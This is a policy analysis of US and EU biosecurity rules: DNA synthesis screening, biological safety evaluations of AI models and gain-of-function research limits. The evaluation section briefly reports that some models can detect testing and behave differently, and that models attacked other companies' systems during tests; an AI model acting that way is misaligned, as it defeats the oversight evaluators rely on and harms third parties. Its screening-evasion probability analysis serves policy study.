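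The two systems can apply to the same purchase. For example, an American university might pass part of a National Institutes of Health grant to a laboratory in Ghent that studies influenza. Suppose that in 2028, after the EU has adopted Chapter VIII unchanged, the laboratory orders a 900-letter gene from a German company.

The Ghent laboratory is a subrecipient of US federal funding, so it must check that the German company is on the American list of Adherent Suppliers. If the company isn't listed, the purchase breaks the terms of the subaward, even though it is legal in Belgium and Germany. The laboratory could lose its funding, and the violation could count against the whole university. A colleague with only Belgian funding could buy the same gene from the same company without this risk.

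If the company is on the list, it sends the order to its NIST-verified screener. If the gene comes from a harmless organism, the screener finds nothing and the company ships the order. The European rules would add a customer check only if the gene were a product of concern, whereas the American sequence check applies to every order over the threshold.

An order for a gene from a dangerous strain of influenza would take longer. The screener flags it and reports it to the American authorities, and the company asks what the laboratory wants it for. Under European law the company must also record the sale and, unless it has done a similar check within five years, assess the laboratory's need. The laboratory's publications and biosafety approval should satisfy both sets of rules. The company must then keep its records for eight years under American rules, though European law requires only three.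 It must also comply with EU data protection law if it sends a customer's personal details to the FBI.

If a customer's explanation does not make sense, the company must refuse the order and notify the national contact point within 24 hours. It must also report any unresolved concern to the American authorities. Two governments may then investigate the same scientist, and neither set of rules requires them to tell each other. The extra paperwork is modest for one order but could be substantial for a company with thousands of customers, so some favour mutual recognition of screening certificates.

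### Why partial coverage fails

A buyer whom one supplier refuses can try another. If a share *s* of suppliers screen, the chance that a supplier chosen at random screens is *s*. The chance that *k* suppliers chosen at random all screen is *s* multiplied by itself *k* times, or *s*<sup>k</sup>. The chance of meeting at least one that does not is therefore:

1 − *s*<sup>k</sup>

With 90 per cent of suppliers screening and five attempts, this is 1 − 0.9<sup>5</sup>, or 41 per cent.

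| Share of suppliers that screen | One attempt | Five attempts | Ten attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80 per cent | 20 per cent | 67 per cent | 89 per cent |
| 90 per cent | 10 per cent | 41 per cent | 65 per cent |
| 99 per cent | 1 per cent | 5 per cent | 10 per cent |

The calculation assumes that the buyer chooses at random among many suppliers, without knowing which ones screen. It also assumes that every supplier that screens catches the order, that those that don't screen fill it, and that a refusal has no consequences for the buyer. None of this is quite true, and changing these assumptions can alter the result a great deal.

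Screening is imperfect. If suppliers that screened caught only nine in ten dangerous orders, 90 per cent coverage would stop 81 per cent of such orders from a buyer choosing suppliers at random. The buyer's chance of at least one success in five attempts would rise from 41 per cent with perfect screening to 65 per cent. A buyer who knew which suppliers did not screen would need only one attempt. Monrad and colleagues therefore want policies to keep malicious buyers from easily identifying the weak suppliers. Legitimate buyers need the public list of Adherent Suppliers to comply with NSTM-6, but the list also helps malicious buyers narrow down where unscreened DNA might be available, although a company that is not on the list may still screen.

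Reporting refused orders lowers a buyer's chance of eventually succeeding. If each refusal led to a report that stopped the buyer half the time, the chance of success in five attempts at 90 per cent coverage would fall from 41 to about 18 per cent. Without reporting, coverage would have to rise to about 96 per cent to have the same effect. The one-half is an invented figure, but the comparison shows why the duty to report matters as much as the duty to refuse. Reporting only helps if the authorities act before the buyer's next order arrives and, if that order goes to a supplier in another country, if the authorities in the two countries share the information.

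There is no reliable public count of how many suppliers screen orders. One claim in circulation puts the share at only 15 per cent, with an unconfirmed attribution to the International Biosecurity and Biosafety Initiative for Science (IBBIS), a Geneva organisation that offers a free screening tool. If the figure were right, a buyer who tried two suppliers at random would have a 98 per cent chance of finding at least one that did not screen. Any such percentage depends on whether resellers count as suppliers and whether checking sequences but not customers counts as screening. A few large companies may fill most orders, so the share of orders screened could be much higher than the share of suppliers that screen, though a malicious buyer can choose a small supplier.

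Sentinel Bio aims for more than 80 per cent of suppliers to screen both orders and customers by 2030. This would stop many careless or impatient buyers. According to the table, however, a persistent buyer would still probably succeed within five attempts, unless reporting or uncertainty about which suppliers screen made further attempts risky.

For the same reason, an agreement between the US and the EU would help only up to a point. About 34 per cent of the world's DNA synthesis providers are in China, according to ChinaTalk. If every supplier elsewhere screened and no Chinese supplier did, someone who tried five suppliers at random would have an 87 per cent chance of finding at least one that did not screen. This is a worst case, since some Chinese companies may screen and customs may inspect a foreign parcel. Chinese suppliers that want to sell to federally funded American laboratories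 will also have to qualify under NSTM-6. *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point* (Hopkins, 2026) suggests that access to the American market could spread screening around the world without a treaty. The incentive is weakest for suppliers with no American customers. *The Biological Weapons Convention in the Age of Synthetic Nucleic Acids* (Alexanian and colleagues, 2026) discusses another route, a statement on synthetic DNA and RNA under the convention, to which China belongs.

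### Cost, false alarms and confidentiality

Screening costs money, and Gammack acknowledges that it delays some orders and occasionally forces a company to turn away revenue. Supporters of a mandate reply that the software need not be expensive. AEI's *Competitive Compliance* (2026) lists three free, open-source tools, including IBBIS's, and reports that many companies already screen and favour a legal requirement. Companies using free software must still pay staff to investigate matches, and a small supplier has fewer orders over which to spread that cost.

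Large suppliers that already screen would gain if the law imposed the same cost on cheaper rivals. Their support for a mandate is therefore partly self-interested, and Hopkins lists regulatory capture, in which an industry shapes rules to its own advantage, as a risk. A rule that required an expensive commercial screener would favour the largest companies much more than one that set a standard any tool could meet and had NIST test the free tools as well.

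False alarms are hard to avoid because almost every order is harmless. If one order in a million were malicious and the software wrongly flagged 1 per cent of the rest, reviewers would see about 10,000 harmless orders for each malicious one. They would be tempted to approve flagged orders without much thought, and scientists would lose time. The 50-nucleotide threshold could make this worse.

Suppliers need to be able to clear legitimate customers quickly. The European proposal to let them rely on earlier checks would help, since most flagged orders presumably come from laboratories that regularly work on pathogens. NIST could also publish each screener's false-alarm rate, which would give suppliers a reason to choose an accurate one. Some errors will remain, and a government that wants to miss fewer threats has to accept that more innocent customers will be reviewed.

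Customers also worry about confidentiality. A drug company's order may reveal a product that it has not yet patented, and under NSTM-6 an outside screener may process the order and send it to the FBI if it is flagged. SecureDNA, one of the free tools, reduces this exposure by comparing orders with its database in encrypted form, so the operator does not see what the customer is buying. This protects the great majority of orders, which match nothing, but someone still has to look at a flagged sequence to decide whether the customer should have it.

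One of the European warning signs, a request for unusual confidentiality, could also be difficult to apply. Drug companies often ask for secrecy, so suppliers would need to know what is normal in the industry before treating such a request as suspicious. The Commission could explain this in its guidance. Otherwise, a cautious supplier might report ordinary commercial customers to the police and could still miss an experienced attacker, who would not ask for secrecy.

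## Testing AI models for biological danger

Developers and governments run biological safety evaluations to learn whether an AI model could help someone work out what DNA to order to cause harm. DNA suppliers can intervene only later, when that person places the order. EU law requires these evaluations for the most capable general-purpose models, but most of this testing is voluntary in the United States.

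### What an evaluation measures

A biological safety evaluation tests whether a model could help someone cause harm with biology, and whether its safeguards would prevent this. Testers usually switch the safeguards off to measure what the model can do, because refusals would hide its capabilities. They then test the safeguards by switching them back on and trying to get past them.

The quickest capability tests are exam questions, which a computer can mark within minutes. Experts usually have to mark longer tasks, such as planning an experiment or operating DNA design software. Trials with people most directly measure uplift, or how much a model helps its users, but they take much longer. These trials also have to use harmless organisms, so testers must judge how far the results apply to dangerous ones.

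FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* describes DualChem, a recent American set of 600 chemistry questions that Scale AI developed with CAISI. The questions are realistic and ambiguous, since the same process may yield a useful material or a harmful one. Scale tested about 30 leading models, which typically answered half the questions correctly, and the best answered about 67 per cent correctly. Models usually answered even when they recognised a question as potentially dual-use. The developers have kept the questions private because a model trained on them could score well without being more capable.

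A company may declare that a model has passed when its scores stay below a threshold, but this is limited evidence of safety, partly because the tests are small. Suppose 20 novices attempt a task with a model's help and all fail. If each had a chance *p* of succeeding, the probability of 20 failures would be (1 − *p*)<sup>20</sup>, which stays above 5 per cent until *p* reaches about 14 per cent. The test therefore cannot confidently rule out that roughly one novice in seven would succeed.

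Tests of safeguards have the same problem. If 1,000 attempts to get past a classifier all fail, the true success rate could still be 0.3 per cent. At that rate, an attacker who made 1,000 independent attempts would have a 95 per cent chance of getting through at least once. Developers can make that many attempts impractical by banning accounts after a few suspicious requests.

A passing result applies only to the model as the testers used it. Someone else may write better prompts, connect the model to biological software or retrain it on new data. Some models can also detect when they are being tested and may behave differently.

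### What the EU requires of developers

The EU AI Act sets out what the developer of a very capable general-purpose model has to do:

1. It estimates how much computation training takes. Above 10<sup>25</sup> operations the act presumes systemic risk, and the developer has two weeks to notify the Commission. It may argue that its model is an exception, but the Commission decides. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold.
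2. It evaluates the model, including through adversarial testing, which means organised attempts to find weaknesses and ways to misuse it.
3. It assesses the systemic risks that the model could pose in the EU and reduces them.
4. It reports serious incidents to the AI Office without undue delay.
5. It protects the model and the hardware that holds it against cyberattacks and theft.

The duties took effect in August 2025, but models already on the market then have until August 2027 to comply.

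The act gives little detail on how to test for biological danger. Independent experts drafted a Code of Practice to fill this gap, and the Commission published it in July 2025. Signing is voluntary, but a developer that does not sign has the same legal duties and must show in some other way that it meets them. The signatories include OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and the French company Mistral, according to Arab48's *قانون الذكاء الاصطناعي الأوروبي يدخل اختبار الإنفاذ العملي* (2026).

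The Code's safety chapter requires every signatory to assess four risks, including chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear attacks and accidents. A model poses this risk if it significantly lowers the barriers for malicious actors or significantly increases the harm they could do. The definition therefore includes help for experts as well as novices.

Each signatory writes a framework that defines levels of risk and explains which ones it will accept. It tests the model, compares the results with those levels and sends the AI Office a report, normally by the day of release. Independent evaluators must also test the model, unless it is similar to one already shown to be safe or the signatory has searched for qualified evaluators and found none. The second exception could matter in biology, where few people have both the expertise and the security arrangements to do the work.

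The Code's main weakness is that companies define their own levels of acceptable risk. Two developers could get identical results on a virology test, and one might release its model while the other held back. The AI Office can challenge a lax framework, but it would have to argue about what risk is acceptable, because the law sets no pass mark for biological tests. The Code also lifts its security commitment for a model that is less capable than one whose weights anyone can download. This exemption makes sense for general ability, but a model that is weaker overall might still be stronger in virology.

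Signatories must also decide who within the company is responsible for these risks. *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026), by DG CNECT, the Commission department that includes the AI Office, divides this responsibility into oversight, ownership, support and monitoring, and assurance. The people responsible must have enough staff, money, information and computing power. Without such a division, the team that wants to release a model could also decide whether it passed its tests.

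### What the AI Office can do

The AI Office has been able to enforce these duties since 2 August 2026. It can demand documents and, if these are insufficient, test a model itself or appoint independent experts to do so. It can request access to the model through the developer's interface or, if necessary, access to the source code. *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026) reports that these evaluations can take place before a model is released.

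A spokesman said in September that in extreme cases the Commission could restrict, withdraw or even recall a model, according to *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* (Cornelißen, 2026). Fines can reach €15 million or 3 per cent of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

The Office sent its first requests for information in late August. Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* describes two sets. One asked developers of advanced models about safety, security, independent evaluations and monitoring after release. The other asked more than 30 companies about copyright and training data. Mätzler writes in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that the letters were titled "Simple request for information". They are a preliminary step and do not mean that a company has broken the law.

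Biology does not seem to be the Commission's immediate priority. Its requests for information followed incidents in which AI models from OpenAI and Anthropic attacked other companies' systems during tests. Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's executive vice-president for technology, said that the present risks were mainly in cybersecurity and described biological weapons as a graver danger for the future, according to AWP's *Brüssel fordert Infos von OpenAI und Anthropic wegen KI-Angriffen*. That danger may be close, since Anthropic, in its ratings, already treats some of its models as able to help novices with known weapons.

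### What the act leaves out

The EU AI Act does not apply to AI systems that are supplied or used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes. A defence ministry could therefore use such a system to study biological threats without having to comply with the act. The exclusion depends on the system's use rather than the type of organisation, so a company that also sold the system to hospitals would have to comply for those sales. The exclusion mentions only systems, so lawyers could disagree about whether it covers a general-purpose model that a company built solely for an intelligence service.

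The research exclusion matters more for biology. It covers models that developers create and put into service solely for scientific research and development, and another provision exempts research and testing before a model reaches the market. A university that built a protein-design model for its own scientists could rely on the exclusion. Its claim would be weaker if it then posted the weights online for anyone, including drug companies, though it could argue that drug discovery is also research. Because the exclusion depends on a model's purpose and not on its danger, a specialist model of viral evolution might be exempt while a chatbot with less knowledge of virology is not.

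### Testing in the United States

The Biden administration set up CAISI within NIST in 2023 as the AI Safety Institute, and the Trump administration renamed it in 2025. No statute created it, so it relies on agreements with companies and on NIST's general authority to do research and develop voluntary standards. OpenAI and Anthropic signed such agreements in 2024, giving it access to major new models before and after release. It cannot test an unreleased model without the company's agreement.

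CAISI is also small. Its budget is $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's, according to the Associated Press article *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting to the*. In autumn 2026 it became the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), to match President Trump's preferred term for AI. It has no permanent director and has stopped publishing its findings on how safely AI systems perform. Two former officials told the Associated Press that its staff had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. Critics fear that officials could soften results to suit the industry, while others think that access to the president's circle might bring more money and influence. Outsiders cannot judge the center's recent work on biology if it does not publish any.

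The White House has concentrated on cybersecurity. An executive order in June 2026 encouraged developers to give the government 30 days of access to their models before release, down from 90 in earlier drafts, according to Washington Technology's *Trump signs AI executive order after postponement last month* (2026). *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models’ hacking powers* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the administration completed a voluntary framework for testing models' hacking abilities in August. The administration had still not released the text in September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*, so the public could not check whether it also covered biology.

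The White House Accord on Super Intelligence does mention biology. President Trump and the leaders of Google, Meta, Nvidia, Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI signed it in September 2026. The wording in The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* commits each company to four layers of control:

- internal controls that monitor models in areas "like cybersecurity, biosecurity, and chemical threats";
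- an internal team that checks whether those controls work;
- an independent external auditor or evaluator;
- an independent committee of the board that receives their reports and ensures that the company fixes any problems.

These layers resemble the responsibilities in the EU's Code, and a company could probably use the same committee and auditor for both. But according to Business Standard's *US AI accord*, the accord doesn't appoint a common auditor or prescribe a test method. An auditor might confirm that a company ran its biological tests as planned without asking whether they were hard enough.

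Reuters' *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* reports that the signatories agreed in December 2026 to form the internal teams and hire auditors by the end of the month. They also agreed to have minimum standards for internal controls by 31 January 2027, and aim to hold the first board reviews by then. The only control the report describes in any detail concerns models that enter technical systems unexpectedly, so it is too early to say what the accord will add on biology.

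The government has also sent mixed signals about reporting incidents. *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026) reports that the president's new AI task force, the Super Intelligence Force, told developers in October to report them. A month later, according to Shorouk News' *توصية أمريكية لشركات الذكاء الاصطناعي على الإبلاغ عن حوادث الأمن السيبراني*, its members recommended that agencies encourage reporting by limiting companies' liability for cybersecurity incidents for 12 months. CAISI and two security agencies have also issued ten voluntary practices for handling incidents in which AI agents act without instruction during training and testing, according to ExecutiveGov's *NIST, NSA, CISA Issue AI Incident Response Practices*. These practices would not help much with a customer who deliberately used a model to plan a biological attack.

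### California's law

California has gone further than the federal government. Its Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) took effect in January 2026. The act applies to developers of models trained with more than 10<sup>26</sup> operations, ten times the EU's threshold. Its main duties fall on those developers with annual revenue above $500 million.

These companies must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risk and follow it. The law defines this as the risk that a model will contribute materially to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or to more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The listed causes include expert-level help with a biological weapon. The definition excludes information that is already publicly available in much the same form, so the law, like a good uplift study, focuses on what a model adds.

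A large developer must publish a summary of its risk assessment before or when it releases a model, and say how far outside evaluators took part. It must report critical safety incidents to the state's emergency services office within 15 days, or tell an appropriate authority within 24 hours if there is imminent danger of death or serious injury. The law also protects employees who report serious dangers. The state attorney general can seek up to $1 million per violation.

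SB 53 usefully makes a company's own promises legally binding, but a company can therefore reduce its legal exposure by promising less. The law does not let officials test a model or stop its release.

| Measure | Binding on developers? | If a developer ignores it |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act duties for models with systemic risk | Yes, for models on the EU market | Fines; the Commission can restrict or withdraw the model |
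| EU Code of Practice | No | The developer must show compliance with the act in another way |
| CAISI testing and early access | No | No penalty |
| White House accord | No | No penalty in the accord itself |
| SB 53 | Yes, chiefly for large developers | Up to $1 million for each violation |

If a large American developer kept a model out of Europe, SB 53 would still require a framework and a published assessment, but no regulator could order the company to add safeguards.

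### A hard case: ESM3

These laws and agreements mainly target models like those behind chatbots. The EU's category is hard to apply to other models, such as the ESM3 family of protein-design models. A user gives an ESM3 model part of a protein's sequence, structure or function, and it predicts the rest.

Qureshi and colleagues argued in May 2026 that the Commission should designate ESM3 as a general-purpose model with systemic risk, though they accept that it does not appear to count as one now. Their case depends on ESM3 being general enough, fitting into many other products and having dangerous enough abilities.

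The argument that ESM3 is a general-purpose model relies on a recital, or explanatory passage, in the EU's AI Act. It suggests that a model should count as general if it has at least a billion parameters (the numbers that make up its weights) and was trained at large scale. Even the smallest ESM3 model has 1.4 billion. The ESM3 family can also generate sequences, predict structures and annotate functions, which could amount to a wide range of distinct tasks. The best objection is that all these tasks concern proteins. The Commission's guidelines use the ability to generate language as a criterion for generality, and they exclude models that only play chess or simulate physical systems. The guidelines are not binding, but to classify ESM3 as general, the Commission would have to explain why designing proteins is a broader ability than simulating the weather.

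ESM3 can clearly be integrated into other software, since laboratories can feed its designs into screening and testing systems. But this is weak evidence that ESM3 is a general-purpose model, because many narrow models can be integrated too.

The argument about danger draws on seven steps, from the intention to attack to the release of a pathogen. Qureshi and colleagues judge that ESM3 could make four of these easier: designing an agent, learning from tests, building it and weaponising it. They also point out that the act lists biological sequences among the types of input and output that the Commission may consider when designating a model. However, they acknowledge that their ratings are judgements, not experimental results. The act also defines high-impact capabilities by comparison with the most advanced general-purpose models. ESM3 may surpass those models at designing proteins, but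 it cannot do most of what they do.

The guidelines also treat the use of more than 10<sup>23</sup> operations in training as one sign that a model is general-purpose. Qureshi and colleagues attribute 1.07 × 10<sup>24</sup> operations to the smallest ESM3, but this figure probably belongs to the largest. By a common rule of thumb, training takes about six operations per parameter for each token, or unit of data. For the 771 billion tokens they cite, the smallest version, with 1.4 billion parameters, would need about 6 × 10<sup>21</sup> operations, and the largest, with 98 billion, about 4.5 × 10<sup>23</sup>. If these estimates are right, then even without the language requirement, the smallest version, which anyone can download, would fall below the guidelines' threshold, while the largest would exceed it.

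If ESM3 does not qualify, its developer has no duty under the act to assess biological risk, secure the larger models' weights or report incidents to the AI Office. It may still do these things voluntarily, and it already filters requests to the larger models. The Commission could revise its guidelines without any other institution's consent. Amending the act to let the Commission designate a dangerous model, whether or not it is general-purpose, would be more secure but would take years. Designation under the present text would be faster, though the developer could challenge it in court. None of these steps would recall the copies of the smallest model.

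The revoked 2023 US executive order instead set a separate reporting threshold for models trained mainly on biological data, which avoids the argument about generality. NTI's *Risky Business* explains that this threshold was a thousandth of the general one because such models need less computation to become capable. But it was also 10<sup>23</sup> operations, so it would probably not have covered the smallest ESM3 either. NTI recommends that governments also consider the amount and kind of training data, which would better indicate a small model's dangers.

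### What the AI Office and CAISI share

The two bodies have had formal contact since 2024, when the EU and the United States announced a dialogue between them on tools for evaluating AI models. CAISI was then still called the AI Safety Institute. Their technical meeting that July covered the labelling of AI-generated content, government computing infrastructure and uses of AI for the public good, none of which bears directly on whether a model can help someone make a virus.

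The United States and the EU also joined the international network of AI safety institutes, which first met in San Francisco in November 2024. Its other founding members were Australia, Canada, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea and the United Kingdom. In the network's early joint exercises, several institutes ran the same tests and compared their results. The tests examined how models perform in different languages and how AI agents handle sensitive information, fraud and cybersecurity. Such exercises show where small differences in method change a score, which institutes need to know before relying on each other's results. The exercises did not require anyone to exchange dangerous biological information.

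The American and British institutes showed in late 2024 that closer cooperation is possible. They jointly tested a version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1 before release, including for biological ability. Both companies gave the institutes access voluntarily. The British institute is not a regulator, so a company could show it an unfinished model without fear of a fine. A developer may be more guarded with the AI Office, which could use what it learns in an enforcement case.

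The AI Office and CAISI also see models at different times. A company that follows the June order gives the US government access a month before release, while a signatory of the EU's Code normally sends its report by the day of release. The AI Office can ask for more, but its authority depends on the developer placing the model on the EU market. If an American company offered a model with exceptional biological abilities only to vetted users in the United States, the Office would have little legal basis to demand access. Developers are most likely to restrict their most dangerous models this way, so European officials could know the least about them.

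Test results are difficult to share because a detailed report of a successful biological test might be a guide to causing harm, and sending it to Brussels could count as an export of controlled technology. If the US government classified the result, only cleared officials could see it. A 2007 agreement between the EU and the United States on protecting each other's classified information provides a legal channel, but each side still decides what to release. The institutes could more easily exchange test methods, or tell each other that a model had crossed a threshold without passing on its answers.

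The EU may have difficulty sharing information with the United States. The AI Act requires the Commission to protect companies' confidential information, including trade secrets. It allows exchanges with "regulatory authorities" in other countries under a confidentiality arrangement, but CAISI might not qualify because it tests models and is not a regulator. In that case, the AI Office might be unable to send CAISI a report showing that an American company's model had failed a biological test without the developer's consent.

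## Limits on high-risk research and on funding it abroad

Some of the knowledge that developers test AI models for came from laboratories that study dangerous viruses. Governments fund much of this work, so they can refuse to fund the riskiest experiments or attach conditions to the rest.

The rules on high-risk research have three aims that people often confuse. Biosafety means preventing accidents, such as a scientist catching the virus she works on. Oversight of dangerous experiments means deciding whether the work should be done at all, since it might create a worse virus or show others how to make one. Research security means preventing theft and the unwanted transfer of knowledge, for instance to a foreign military. "Biosecurity" can refer to either of the last two. Wolinetz (2024) told the US Senate that biosafety protects people from pathogens, while biosecurity keeps pathogens away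 from anyone who might misuse them.

A laboratory with perfect containment might still make a flu virus spread more easily and then publish the method. In August 2026 the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the largest public funder of biomedical research, proposed new biosafety rules for all biohazards (NIH, 2026). The draft is separate from the policy on dangerous experiments and foreign research that the White House issued a month earlier.

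### The American policy of July 2026

President Trump's Executive Order 14292 of May 2025 called for an end to "dangerous gain-of-function research", which broadly means experiments that make a pathogen more harmful. In a June 2025 notice, NIH ended its support for such work in "countries of concern" and in countries with inadequate oversight, and suspended it elsewhere. The notice also covered collaborations that NIH did not fund. *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) set the permanent rules more than a year later.

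The policy prohibits federal funding for research that seeks, achieves or has a substantial risk of achieving any of these outcomes:

- making a biological agent more harmful, which includes creating mirror organisms (built from mirror images of life's normal molecules);
- weakening immunity to the agent or the effect of a vaccine;
- making it resistant to useful drugs or harder to detect;
- making it more stable, more transmissible or easier to disseminate;
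- changing which hosts or tissues it infects;
- making people, animals or plants more susceptible to it;
- creating or recreating an eradicated or extinct agent.

The research must also be capable of causing "significant negative societal consequences", such as a surge in hospital admissions that impairs the health system. This condition greatly narrows the prohibition, because the seven outcomes alone would cover a lot of ordinary biology. The policy counts any microorganism that can harm a living thing as a biological agent, even if the living thing is a bacterium. A doctor who adapted a bacteriophage to attack more strains of a hospital infection would therefore be changing an agent's host range. Her work would fall outside the prohibition only because it is unlikely to harm society.

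The 2024 policy that this one replaces relied mainly on lists of pathogens. Judging research by its consequences, like screening DNA orders by function, can catch dangers that are on no list, but reviewers may disagree about those consequences.

The policy makes that judgement harder than it needs to be. It allows "potential" gain-of-function research after a review, and defines potential as an outcome that experts would expect with "a non-trivial likelihood". Scientists must therefore distinguish a non-trivial likelihood, which leads to a review, from a substantial risk, which leads to a prohibition, but the policy gives no figure for either. Its definitions also say that a risk mitigation plan is not a plan for allowing potential gain-of-function research, although researchers must write one to get such research approved.

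The other restricted category is "international research of concern". Agencies may not fund life sciences research in a country of concern, or by an institution or individual of concern anywhere else outside the United States. The ban covers even harmless work, such as a study of crop yields. Before funding other foreign research that could pose a threat, an agency must assess the risk and the quality of oversight.

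### Duties and penalties

A project that might count as gain-of-function research passes through several hands:

1. The lead scientist states in writing whether the proposal meets either definition. A designated official at the institution certifies the application.
2. If it might, the scientist and a review committee of at least five experts at the institution analyse the risks and benefits. They complete a full assessment and a mitigation plan if an agency is considering the proposal for funding.
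3. A single federal review body makes a recommendation, normally within 90 days. The policy calls it an "independent third-party" body, but the funding agencies set it up and government officials sit on it.
4. The funding agency decides.

Scientists must keep checking their work after they receive funding. If an experiment unexpectedly meets the definition of dangerous gain-of-function research, they must stop at once and tell the agency within 24 hours. The review body may audit up to a quarter of scientists' declarations that their work was not covered.

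The penalties are much the same as those under NSTM-6, the DNA screening policy issued under the same order. They include loss of federal life sciences funding for up to five years and possible fraud claims.

An institution that takes federal money must report any potential or dangerous gain-of-function research it hosts with other funding, but the policy does not prohibit this research. The policy only strongly encourages institutions without federal money to comply, and warns that not doing so may affect later applications. The White House acknowledges that stopping all such work in the United States would need legislation.

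### A European laboratory with American money

Suppose the Ghent influenza laboratory wants NIH funding for a project on bird flu. For new grants of this kind, NIH requires a lead applicant in the United States and makes a separate, linked award to the foreign laboratory, according to Harvard Medical School's *Regulatory and Policy Changes*. NIH would therefore deal with Ghent directly.

It would first check who was taking part. Belgium is unlikely to be a country of concern, but NIH would have to refuse the project if a scientist in Ghent were an individual of concern. The executive order gives China as an example of a country of concern, while the policy itself names none. Officials had until 17 November 2026 to draw up lists of countries, institutions and people, which they will publish only "as appropriate". A university might therefore be unable to check every partner itself.

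Whether NIH could fund the work would then depend on the experiment. It could not pay the laboratory to adapt bird flu to spread through the air between mammals, however good the containment. Ron Fouchier did this with ferrets in Rotterdam in 2011, using NIH money. Wain-Hobson's *New USG policy for stopping dangerous GOF research*, which supports the policy, gives Fouchier's work as an example of what the policy now forbids.

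If the laboratory instead grew the virus with antibodies to see which mutations escape them, the work could help vaccine makers but might also produce a virus that evades immunity. The federal body would probably review it. The scientists could lower the risk by putting only the flu virus's surface protein on a harmless particle that cannot reproduce. Sequencing samples from dead birds would normally raise no gain-of-function question.

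NIH would also have to judge the oversight in Ghent. The head of the funding agency decides this, consulting the Secretary of State where appropriate. The policy does not recognise any country's system in advance. Its summary table calls for an assessment only of threatening research in countries with inadequate oversight, but the main text requires agencies to ensure that every foreign institution they fund meets American biosafety and biosecurity standards.

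European oversight could therefore count as adequate, but not automatically. A Belgian biosafety permit would be good evidence that the laboratory can contain the virus, but it would not show that anyone had considered whether the results could be misused. If the project had gain-of-function potential, the university would probably need its own review committee and designated official as well, because the policy has no exception for foreign institutions. Agencies choose their own assessment methods, so NIH and the Department of Agriculture might reach different conclusions about the same laboratory.

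In late November 2026, the laboratory still could not have known how the policy applied to it. NIH's guidance was due by November 17, but Harvard Medical School's list of rule changes still placed the policy under future changes and showed no such guidance. Projects that NIH has already flagged stay paused in the meantime, according to NIH's *USG Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026).

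### What European rules cover

EU law is strongest on biosafety. One directive protects workers from biological agents, and another governs genetically modified microorganisms in laboratories. A laboratory needs its national authority's consent before starting the riskiest work with modified organisms. The authority considers how dangerous the organism would be if it escaped and how to contain it, but does not have to consider whether someone could misuse the published results.

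Oversight of dangerous experiments is mainly a national matter, and countries differ. Denmark requires a licence to hold certain pathogens and related materials, and its biosecurity centre inspects the laboratories. Germany relies largely on ethics committees, whose advice on security-relevant research is generally not binding. In 2012, after Fouchier had finished his experiment, the Dutch government used export law to make him obtain a licence before publishing the results in an American journal.

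The EU can also set conditions on its own money. Applicants to Horizon Europe, its main research programme, must say whether others could misuse their results. The Commission can then send a proposal for ethics or security review, demand safeguards or refuse to fund it. The programme's list of research it never funds concerns human cloning, heritable genetic changes and embryos, but does not include making viruses more dangerous. In their 2025 briefing, the Centre for Future Generations and its partners asked the EU to make funding for work on high-consequence pathogens depend on biosecurity standards, and to update its 2019 guidelines on dual-use research. A 2021 Commission recommendation covers the narrower matter of how universities can comply with export controls.

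In May 2024, the Council of the EU adopted a recommendation that governments, funders and universities assess research security risks before they cooperate with foreign partners. These risks are the unwanted transfer of sensitive knowledge, foreign interference in research, and the use of research to violate EU values. Unlike the American policy, the recommendation is not binding and does not single out any country. The Commission has since been preparing a European Research Area Act, which, if adopted, could give parts of the recommendation legal force.

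Several things therefore fall outside any binding EU-wide rule:

- review of an experiment for possible misuse, whoever pays for it;
- a shared definition of research that is too dangerous to do;
- a common test of whether a laboratory outside the EU has adequate oversight;
- limits on using virus data to train a biological model for research.

If NIH refused to fund the Ghent laboratory's transmission experiment, the laboratory could still apply to a Belgian or EU funder. That funder might also refuse, but no European law would require it to.

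### Research that stays on a computer

Biologists are also building AI models of viruses, and the training data can matter as much as the model's size. Axios' *AI's big biosecurity blind spot* (2026) explains that datasets linking a virus's genes to traits such as transmissibility or immune evasion could make it easier to design a dangerous pathogen. Evo 2's developers left out some virus data, but others can still train models on whatever remains online.

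Suppose the Ghent laboratory used American money to train such a model and never touched a virus. The July policy does not prohibit purely computational research, even research that produces designs for new biological agents, unless an entity of concern is involved. The White House will instead convene a group to monitor AI in biology. European biosafety law covers organisms, not data, and the AI Act's research exclusion would probably apply. The laboratory could therefore train the model under both systems without anyone reviewing its dangers, unless a funder or the university asked for a review.

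| Project | With US federal money | In an EU country |
|---|---|---|
| Making bird flu spread more easily between mammals | Prohibited | Biosafety consent; other review depends on the country and funder |
| Training a model on virus data | Not prohibited | No biosafety consent |
| Training it with a laboratory in a country of concern | Prohibited | University and funder judge the risk |
| Building a virus that the model designed | Prohibited, reviewed or permitted, depending on the expected result | Biosafety consent; other review depends on the country and funder |

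The American rules apply once a proposal includes plans to make what the computer designed. This leaves a gap if different teams do the computer work and the laboratory work. One team could train the model with federal money and publish it, and a privately funded company could then make one of its designs. The research policy would cover neither of them, because the first team planned no experiment and the company took no federal money. A DNA supplier might still refuse the company's order.

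There are good reasons to treat computing differently, since a file cannot infect anyone and reviewing every model trained on virus data would delay a lot of vaccine research. But the policy is inconsistent. It counts an "information hazard" as a possible harm when officials judge a laboratory experiment, yet a model that supplied the same information could escape review. Alexander Norman and Dalan Bailey proposed in Nature that rules on dual-use research should take account of AI, according to Homeland Security News Wire's *Our Picks*.

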